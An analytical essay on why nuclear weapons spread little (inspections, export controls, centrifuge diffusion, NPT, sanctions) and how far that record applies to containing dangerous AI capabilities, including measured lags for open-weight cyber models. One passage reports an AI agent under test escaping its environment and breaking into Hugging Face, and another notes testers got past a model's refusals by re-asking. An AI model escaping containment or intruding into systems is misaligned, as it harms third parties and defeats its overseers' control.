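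For two decades inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly visited only the places that governments had declared. American intelligence trusted this system in 1966, but by the 1980s analysts considered it largely ineffective. They were right about Iraq, where inspectors discovered after the Gulf War that scientists had been working on a bomb at a site the agency regularly visited. About 140 countries have since brought into force an additional protocol, introduced in 1997, that lets inspectors go to undeclared places at short notice and take swabs for traces of uranium. Inspectors still cannot force a country to comply. They report to the agency's board, which can refer the country to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear states has a veto.

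Export controls restrict trade in nuclear equipment. India made the nuclear device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and keeps lists of reactor parts, enrichment equipment and dual-use goods that need an export licence. Members are supposed to sell nuclear technology only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. In 2008 they exempted India from this rule so that the United States and others could sell it civilian nuclear technology.

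Security guarantees give countries less reason to build their own nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend more than 30 countries that have none, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary, and the Soviet Union offered its allies similar protection. American analysts judged in 1960 that the European countries able to build a bomb would hold back as long as they believed the promise. The arrangement fits poorly with the spirit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because several European countries host American bombs, and other governments object to this.

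Governments use sanctions to punish countries that pursue nuclear weapons, but they apply them unevenly. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme in 1979, restored it when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut it again in 1990, once the Soviets had left. It imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests and had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test and has carried out five more. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions.

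### Why the exception is only partial

Prevention failed quickly against the Soviet Union, the most important rival. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and Soviet spies inside the American bomb project gave Moscow its design. Israel, India and Pakistan later built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea, which also armed itself, built up nuclear expertise as a member and then left. All four had outside help, some of it from governments that already had nuclear weapons. Yusuf notes that France gave substantial support to Israel's programme and China to Pakistan's.

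Private suppliers also spread nuclear technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch engineering firm, took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan used the designs to make its bomb. From the late 1980s Khan and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, ordering parts from workshops in several countries through front companies. Libya also received drawings for a weapon. In October 2003 American and allied officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in 2004 and received a pardon the next day.

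Export controls did not stop Khan's customers from buying nuclear weapons technology, but using it remained difficult. Libya had money, machines and a bomb design, yet after several years it had still not enriched a useful amount of uranium. Iran and North Korea got much further because their engineers could copy and improve what they bought.

A count of armed states also leaves out states that could arm quickly. In 2020 Japan had about 10 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for 2,000 weapons by Sokolski's estimate or 1,250 by the IAEA's more cautious measure. Japan accepts full inspection and has shown no sign of wanting a bomb. But the treaty still leaves it able to build a large arsenal quickly if it changes its mind.

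Nuclear-armed countries have come close to disaster with their own weapons. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single switch kept one of them from exploding. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American warships reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. All three cases involve the first two nuclear powers, so stopping the spread after the Soviet Union's first test in 1949 would not have removed the danger.

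Suleyman and Bhaskar conclude that nuclear weapons are among the most contained technologies in history and are still not securely contained. They attribute the containment partly to treaties and the horror the weapons inspire, and partly to how hard and expensive they are to build. Their conclusion depends partly on Suleyman's broad use of "containment", which counts a bomb falling on North Carolina as much a failure as a North Korean test. Accidents are good evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous to own, but little evidence about whether governments can keep them from spreading. Nine countries have them after 81 years, far fewer than almost anyone expected in the 1960s.

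### The regime in late 2026

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed statement, the first time three in a row had failed. Arms Control Today's report, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), describes the final obstacle as a draft sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

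In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026), Mark Goodman points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences, like the 2026 one, each deadlocked over a single regional issue. In 2015 it was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, in 2022 Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2026 Iran. Goodman thinks future conferences should not focus on such disputes. The 2026 conference had other problems besides Iran. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had expired in February.

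The treaty remains legally binding without a conference statement, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded members. Inspections and export controls do not depend on one either. The failure to produce a statement matters more as a sign of whether countries without nuclear weapons still think the bargain is fair.

Iran is testing the non-proliferation regime more directly. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025, and in late September the UN restored the sanctions it had lifted under a 2015 deal limiting Iran's programme. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran has not let the IAEA back into the sites bombed in 2025.

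The IAEA can no longer tell how much bomb-usable material Iran has. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's last estimate, 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, dates from 13 June 2025, and that it cannot establish where the material is now. That uranium was enriched to 60% and contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard if Iran enriched it further. Military strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well. But Iran has declared another plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about it.

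At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Iranian state television (Press TV 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Both sides have a point, since Iran owes the agency access under an agreement it signed, but no country can be eager to show inspectors the location of material that two other countries have been trying to bomb.

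Iranian politicians have meanwhile been debating whether to leave the treaty. Parliament began drafting a bill in September 2025, and lawmakers submitted one to its presiding board a year later, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that by November 2026 they were also discussing a change in nuclear doctrine. Withdrawal would need the supreme leader's approval, according to dpa's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025). Analysts in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) think the threat to leave may be more useful to Tehran than leaving, and the bill's slow progress fits that view. If Iran did give notice, its obligation to accept full inspections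 would end three months later. North Korea exploded its first bomb less than four years after announcing its withdrawal.

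## Why nuclear weapons spread so little

Only about a third of the countries that explored nuclear weapons built them, and many others with the factories and scientists to try never began. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* quotes the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who asked "Why are there so few nuclear weapons states?" about the widening gap between the countries able to build a bomb and those that have one.

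Scholars have given five main explanations: the materials are hard to make, governments restricted the equipment, most countries did not want the bomb, a treaty bound them to that choice, and powerful states punished countries that tried to build it. These explanations are compatible, and each fits some countries better than others, but they have very different implications for other technologies.

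### Materials as a chokepoint

The hardest step in building a nuclear bomb is producing the highly enriched uranium or plutonium it needs, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent more than four-fifths of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made this material, and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory tested how hard the design step was by asking a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a design that would probably have worked.

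Bomb material is also well suited to inspection. A kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, and anyone who wants to make more bomb material has to build, supply and hide a plant. This helps to explain why no terrorist group has a nuclear weapon, and why Libya failed to build one when it had a bomb design but no fuel for it.

It explains much less about richer countries. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil can all enrich uranium, and none of them has a bomb.

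If the difficulty of obtaining fissile material fully explained why nuclear weapons spread so little, another technology could spread as little only if it had an equally difficult chokepoint, which germ weapons and encryption software lack. A chokepoint can also weaken, and the gas centrifuge has already made enrichment far easier. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, recalls that few people paid much attention when General Electric acquired a laser method of enriching uranium in 2006, because decades of laser research had produced nothing commercially viable. Nobody can be sure that the next method will also disappoint.

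### Kemp's centrifuges and the limits of supply controls

The United States was trying to keep centrifuges from other countries well before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1954, American occupation authorities refused to let a German firm sell centrifuges to Brazil (Burr, *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*). But Brazil had German centrifuges running by 1959.

The simpler centrifuge design that later spread came from the Soviet Union, where Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, had helped to develop it. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia, and he described the work in an unclassified report in 1960. About two decades later the head of Iraq's centrifuge programme got a copy, which he said came from an Italian on the original distribution list.

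American officials understood early that centrifuges could help nuclear weapons spread. In a 1960 study, since declassified, the contractor Union Carbide estimated that highly industrial countries such as Sweden would need about five years to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. Intermediate countries such as Israel would need six and a half years, and non-industrial ones such as Egypt would need eight years and outside help (National Security Archive, 2012). The company then built centrifuges itself. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make all the parts and was running a set of connected machines.

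In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department on nonproliferation, argues that what worried these officials has already happened. He concluded that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is within reach of nearly all states, without foreign assistance or any material that export controls could stop. He studied the machine's technical requirements and the history of 21 centrifuge programmes in about 20 countries, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*). He found that technology had once been a barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of 20 countries succeeded without outside help, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives the number as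 14.

Uranium enrichment plants became much smaller after the Second World War, according to figures from Kemp quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres, and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

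A rough calculation shows how many machines that plant would need. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Producing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade, enough for one bomb, takes about 5,400 SWU if the feed is natural uranium and the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235. Zippe's Virginia machine produced about 0.4 SWU a year, and an improved German version about 1. Making one bomb a year would take about 5,400 of the German machines, or more than 12,000 of Zippe's. If each machine occupies a tenth of a square metre, 5,400 of them need 540 square metres, which is indeed the size of a large cafeteria. For the whole plant to cost $20 million, each machine would have to cost less than $3,700.

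The plant is plausible, but building thousands of reliable machines is harder than getting a few to work in a laboratory. Brazil's later centrifuge programme began with ten to twenty people and grew to between 100 and 150. José Goldemberg, a former head of science policy in the Brazilian government, put its total cost by 2005 at about $250 million. Brazil wanted more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year, so the comparison is not exact, but $20 million looks like the least a country could spend if everything went well. Union Carbide also raised its estimates with experience. In 1964 it went from five years to eight for highly industrial countries that did not know about American progress.

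Bomb programmes have become slower, which casts doubt on the idea that the technology has become easier. Hymans calculated in 2012 that countries that started before 1970 took about seven years on average to get a bomb, while the successful ones that started later took about 17. Most of the later programmes failed. Hymans attributes this mainly to bad management, since many of the later programmes were run under dictators who interfered with their scientists. Kemp partly agrees, and told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not.

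The countries that built centrifuges on their own also included some with strong engineering industries, such as Italy and Sweden. Australia did it with three to six researchers in the first three years, but they could draw on universities, metalworking firms and experienced nuclear scientists. The claim that "nearly all states" could do the same is an extrapolation, which is reasonable for a middle-income country today but much less so for the poorest.

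Foreign help, which export controls are supposed to stop, may have slowed some programmes. Montgomery points out that the centrifuge plans A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands were incomplete and described a difficult design that its European owners had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler machine to pursue it. Kemp estimates that Pakistan's final design took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for countries that developed the simple type themselves. Iran and Libya inherited the same difficulties from Khan. His customers also all used the same parts, so once American and British intelligence knew what to look for, they could trace orders back to the factories.

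Montgomery calls the net effect of centrifuges spreading a nonproliferation success, which is too generous. Pakistan made its first bombs with uranium from Khan's centrifuges, and nobody knows whether its engineers would have matched the two-year average on their own. But his account changes what one should expect from export controls. They push a country towards either making its own equipment, which is slow without much industry, or buying it secretly, which may expose the programme.

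Kemp doesn't want to abolish the controls either. Nextgov reports that he still thinks they hold back more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, concludes from Kemp's article that controls make a centrifuge programme harder because the country has to solve every problem itself.

The lesson for other technologies is that supply controls work well while the necessary tools are rare, but become much less effective against competent states once ordinary workshops have them. According to Kemp, this happened with the centrifuge because the technology needed for a bomb stayed the same while countries' industries kept improving. The same would happen with any technology for which an old version is dangerous enough.

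### Countries that could have built the bomb and did not

If many countries could have built nuclear weapons in secret but few did, most presumably did not want them. Englert (2014) summarises the three motives scholars usually give for wanting a bomb: security, domestic politics and prestige. The scheme comes from Scott Sagan's 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, which argues that no single motive fits every case. Pakistan armed because India had. Sagan reads India's 1974 test partly as a struggling prime minister's bid for popularity, and France's bomb as a claim to be a great power.

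A country with a powerful protector has less to fear, and so less reason to build nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s South Korea began a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of its troops, which suggests that American protection had helped to restrain it. But Britain and France built their own bombs while allied with the United States, so a promise of protection is not always enough. Such a promise can also become less credible. In February 2026 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaties* page carried an article under a headline warning that growing tensions with the United States could lead Europe deeper into proliferation.

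Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East and finds that domestic politics explains which of them sought the bomb better than outside threats do. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had nuclear-armed enemies nearby, but their leaders relied on exports and foreign investment to stay in power, and a bomb would have put both at risk. Leaders in Iraq, Libya and North Korea relied on closed economies and hostility to the outside world, so they had less to lose. The theory fits the period after 1970 best. It would not have predicted that the United States, Britain and France, all trading nations, would be among the first four countries to arm.

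In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans argues that the leaders who decide to build a bomb are those who see their country as both threatened by a rival and at least that rival's equal, and that such leaders are rare. Hymans looked for them in speeches by leaders of France, Australia, Argentina and India. John Gorton, Australia's prime minister from 1968 to 1971, was such a leader. He was reluctant to give up the option of building a bomb, and Australia dropped it after he lost office.

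The evidence for demand is strong in one respect, because suppliers' refusals cannot explain why Sweden stopped. Montgomery lists Sweden, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany as countries whose programmes never got beyond exploration, and Brazil and Argentina as countries that went a little further. Montgomery attributes all seven cases largely to a lack of clear motive. But nobody can observe a motive separately from what a government did, so it is easy to say afterwards that a country that did not build a bomb did not want one very much. The three theories also explain many of the same cases, such as Japan, which had an ally, an export economy and a public that remembered Hiroshima.

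Whether a government wants the bomb also depends on how much it costs and who else has it. A government content without one might change its mind if its neighbours armed, so low demand may partly result from the other four explanations. In a 2022 poll, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, so low public demand cannot be why the government has not built any.

If lack of demand is the main reason nuclear weapons spread so little, the nuclear record is mostly evidence about motives, and how far it applies to another technology depends on what people want that technology for. Most countries gave up little by forgoing a bomb, which earns no money and serves mainly to deter attack. They could still have reactors, medical isotopes and research. Similar restraint should be possible with other things that few people want, such as blinding lasers, but the nuclear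 case is no guide to goods that nearly everyone wants.

### What the treaty added

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. Supporters think the treaty works partly by giving members reliable information about each other, so that a government willing to forgo the bomb if its neighbours do can see whether they are complying.

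The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure because countries chose whether to join. John Gorton's government signed it for Australia in 1970 but did not ratify it. Gough Whitlam, who had no interest in a bomb, became prime minister in December 1972, and Australia ratified within two months. Australia's membership and its restraint both followed from who was in office, so it would be a mistake to count the restraint as an effect of the treaty.

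Comparing a treaty's members with non-members could greatly overstate its effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 150 countries join a treaty and three of them (2%) start weapons programmes, while ten stay out and four of them (40%) start programmes. This twentyfold difference would appear even if the treaty had changed nobody's mind, provided that seven countries had always wanted a bomb and four of them had stayed out to remain free to build one.

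*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, tested whether ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a difference beyond a country's existing preferences about nuclear restraint. The study estimated those preferences from each country's other treaty commitments, then compared countries with similar preferences. It found that those that had ratified were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

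Other researchers disagree about the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu surveyed 13 quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which reproduces their survey, discusses whether statistics can settle the question.

There are good reasons to doubt the evidence that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, so a result can depend on how a researcher classifies one or two ambiguous cases, such as Argentina and Brazil. Almost every country now belongs to the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison. Fuhrmann and Lupu's correction can remove only the differences between countries that are reflected in the other treaties they join. A government that joined after privately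 deciding against a bomb because of the cost would still make the treaty look effective.

The study is the best evidence that the treaty had some effect of its own, and it fits what is known about how governments argue internally. Once a country has ratified, officials who want a bomb have to propose breaking a commitment that inspectors monitor, while their opponents only have to defend the law. The effect was probably strongest on undecided governments. The treaty did little to restrain determined ones, such as North Korea and Iraq.

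A treaty on another technology would therefore help most where many governments are already willing to hold back and mainly need to know that others will too. It also needs them to commit fully. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from arms-control treaties that governments signed but never ratified. Its first example is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates weapon sales. The United States, the largest exporter, signed it but did not ratify it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw.

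### Sanctions, threats and strikes

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the Dartmouth political scientist Nicholas Miller, argues that the threat of sanctions deters countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Leaders who fear sanctions most never start one, so the countries that end up under sanctions are those that cared least about them. Sanctions have a poor reputation because these countries, such as North Korea, often carry on regardless. In the late 1970s, American law began to require cuts in aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have rarely stopped a programme under way, but countries that depended heavily on the United States have mostly not begun one.

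South Korea is the main example of American pressure. In 1975 and 1976 American officials told it that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would endanger the whole relationship, including the alliance and loans for its civilian reactors. South Korea cancelled the purchase. It is hard to separate the effect of this pressure from South Korea's own demand for weapons, because the alliance that the Americans threatened also made South Korea feel safer.

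Many analysts expected nuclear power to spread the bomb, since energy programmes train engineers, produce plutonium and provide an excuse for buying sensitive equipment. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with such programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed. He argues that a civilian programme attracts foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. He calls the original fear a partly "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to put these restraints in place. A finding of no significant difference in a small number of cases does not prove that reactors add no risk, and other researchers have found that some kinds of civilian nuclear assistance do increase it.

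Military force has a more mixed record. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 destroyed one route to plutonium, but Saddam Hussein responded with a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, which ended only because Iraq lost a war ten years later. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The recent strikes on Iran damaged its known enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to account for its uranium. Sabotage has also delayed weapons programs. Montgomery notes that knowledge of the Khan network's equipment helped the attackers who used the Stuxnet computer virus against Iran's centrifuges.

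Pressure on a country not to build nuclear weapons works only where a powerful state has leverage and chooses to use it. No state had enough leverage to stop the Soviet Union or China. The United States had plenty of leverage over Pakistan in the 1980s but gave priority to its Cold War aims.

This explanation applies to another technology only if a few powerful governments agree on the danger, can see who is building what, and supply something that other countries cannot easily replace. It would fail if those governments were competing to get the technology first. The United States and the Soviet Union competed over the size of their arsenals, but they shared an interest in preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

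### How well the comparison with AI holds

People who want to restrict AI often cite the nuclear record, but most of the conditions behind it are weaker or absent for AI. Low demand, for example, did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons but will not limit the spread of AI. In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn called nonproliferation the wrong framework, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, and businesses and governments everywhere want it for ordinary work.

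Nuclear technology also has a measurable line between civilian and military use. Reactor fuel at 5% enrichment cannot explode, and an inspector can check the percentage. Nobody has found a comparable test for AI, which is one reason Vaynman and Volpe expect AI arms control to fail.

AI models are also information, so copying one takes almost no work, whereas every kilogram of enriched uranium takes work to produce. Montgomery, who is otherwise sceptical that new technologies will upset the nuclear balance, accepts that digital ones are much harder to keep from spreading. The effort needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, as in Toner's imaginary history of shrinking bombs. Kemp showed that real bombs have become easier to build too, but this took decades, and building one still requires thousands of machines.

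Private companies lead the development of AI and earn money by spreading it, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes and could keep them secret. Outsiders also find it harder to judge a rival's AI than its nuclear weapons. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can record a nuclear test, but a company can train a dangerous model without telling anyone.

Specialised chips are the closest thing AI has to a nuclear chokepoint, because the most advanced models need very large numbers of them and few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking these chips much as inspectors track enriched uranium. The analogy applies to making new models but not to copying existing ones.

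AI could also weaken the original nuclear restraints. Montgomery notes that it might help a country design centrifuge parts, but might equally help inspectors find the factory. He expects the net effect to be small, because much of what a bomb programme needs is skill that people learn by practice and cannot write down. Libya and Iran lacked this skill when they bought Khan's centrifuges, which held them back. This barrier may weaken, because an AI system that can diagnose a failing centrifuge would supply some of the skill.

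## The argument for containment

People who favour containment accept that dangerous capabilities spread and get cheaper, and ask what a society can do before that happens. Their argument, as Toner and others have made it for AI, goes roughly like this:

1. Once one AI system has a dangerous capability, other developers will reproduce it, and before long almost anyone will be able to get it.
2. A government that tries to stop this for good will have to take freedoms away from a great many people, and it will still fail.
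3. Some time passes between the first clear warning of the capability and the day when anyone can get it.
4. Defences that people build in that time will greatly reduce the harm.
5. So governments should put most of their effort into those defences, and use restrictions mainly to gain time.

Toner disagrees with supporters of nonproliferation about the remedy, but agrees with them that terrorists will attempt attacks with AI, that society is not set up to stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people.

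### The price of stopping the spread for good

Rules that restrict access to a fixed level of capability have to cover more people each year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had required. A licence requirement set at GPT-3's level would have covered very few companies in 2020 but more than two dozen organisations by 2024. If costs keep falling, it would eventually cover private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues think impractical and undesirable. Secrecy has also been hard to maintain. In 2023 Meta shared its Llama model with researchers on request, and a copy was online within a week.

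In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe what a government would have to do to enforce nonproliferation of AI. It would have to restrict open-weight models and access to capable models that run on their developers' own servers. This would require a licensing system with continuing authority over what companies may release, and possibly limits on where leading researchers may travel or work. Governments would need similar controls for the next powerful digital technology, so their powers would keep growing. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more "extraordinary" the more it targets harms that have not happened, burdens people who would not cause them, and bypasses the ordinary lawmaking process.

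One of their own examples shows that such powers do not always grow. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Government controls on AI also tightened and then eased in 2026. On 2 June President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which companies let the government examine new models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, according to Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute. This was a quick escalation, but the department lifted the restrictions before the end of the month.

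Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. According to Aspen Digital, when Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests to analyse the attack. The company had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

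These drawbacks weigh heavily against a permanent ban but much less against a short delay. They also matter less to someone who expects a harm with no recovery, because that person will accept very large losses to avoid it.

### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer ends when a capability becomes widely available, but its beginning is less obvious. Toner dates it from when someone can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it. On this view, OpenAI's early-2025 warning about novices and known pathogens meant the buffer for that capability had already begun and work on defences should start.

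Short-term limits on access, such as keeping a new model private, lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, and better forecasting lengthens it by starting it earlier. Toner praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps involved in making a biological weapon, because the results give warning of a dangerous capability before the public can download a model that has it.

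The condition for containment to work is simple to write down. Let L be the lag between the first model with a capability and the first such model that anyone can download, F the length of warning before the first model appears, and D the time that defenders need. Defenders are ready in time if

F + L ≥ D

If overhauling hospital computer systems takes 18 months and a new technology takes six months to spread to attackers, defenders need 12 months' warning before the technology appears. A restriction that slows the spread by three months reduces the warning they need to nine months.

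In this formula, a month of earlier warning helps as much as a month of delay, and the warning restricts nobody's freedom. But a warning only helps if people believe it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well known. A restriction slows attackers whether or not anyone believes the forecast, which is a good reason to use both restrictions and warnings.

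The lag also lets defenders work with the best models while attackers have only older ones. Some people argue that defenders with the most advanced systems will therefore always beat attackers with anything less. Toner thinks this will hold to some extent in some cases and treats it as one part of the strategy. Plenty of the necessary work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, does not involve AI.

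### How long the buffer is for hacking

The best measurement of the lag concerns hacking and comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published in July 2026. AISI tested open-weight models, matched them with closed models that had similar results, and counted the months between their release dates.

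One of AISI's tests was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding software flaws, exploiting them and breaking cryptography. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. AISI also uses simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attacked it ten times.

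| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

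AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's result on the network falls outside the 4-to-7-month range. But an attacker will choose the best model available, so GLM-5.2's results matter most, and the range is right for that model.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek 28 cents. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

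AISI's networks have no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. The institute has only a few of these networks, and when a model stalls, it cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. But AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underrates them a little. It also warns that the lag for hacking cannot be used to estimate the lag for other skills, such as biology.

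The study left open whether open-weight developers could follow the much bigger jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Within weeks, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided evidence from a joint test of a new Chinese model by AISI and its American counterpart. The model's developer has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On another test, the strongest models turned 20 of 41 known browser flaws into complete control of the program, and Kimi K3 managed none.

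By those averages the buffer was still open in August. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI take to mean that it can break into small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it a way in. Ten attempts are too few to establish the true success rate, but if it were 10%, an attacker would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). So the buffer had closed for attackers who can tolerate frequent failure but not for those who need a reliable tool, a difference lost in a single figure for the lag.

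### Whether defenders can finish in time

A few months may be too short for the work containment requires. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects. Aspen Digital reports that the scans flagged about 23,000 possible flaws, of which 1,587 turned out to be real and serious. Anthropic reported an estimated 530 of them to the software's maintainers. By 22 May the maintainers had fixed 75, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

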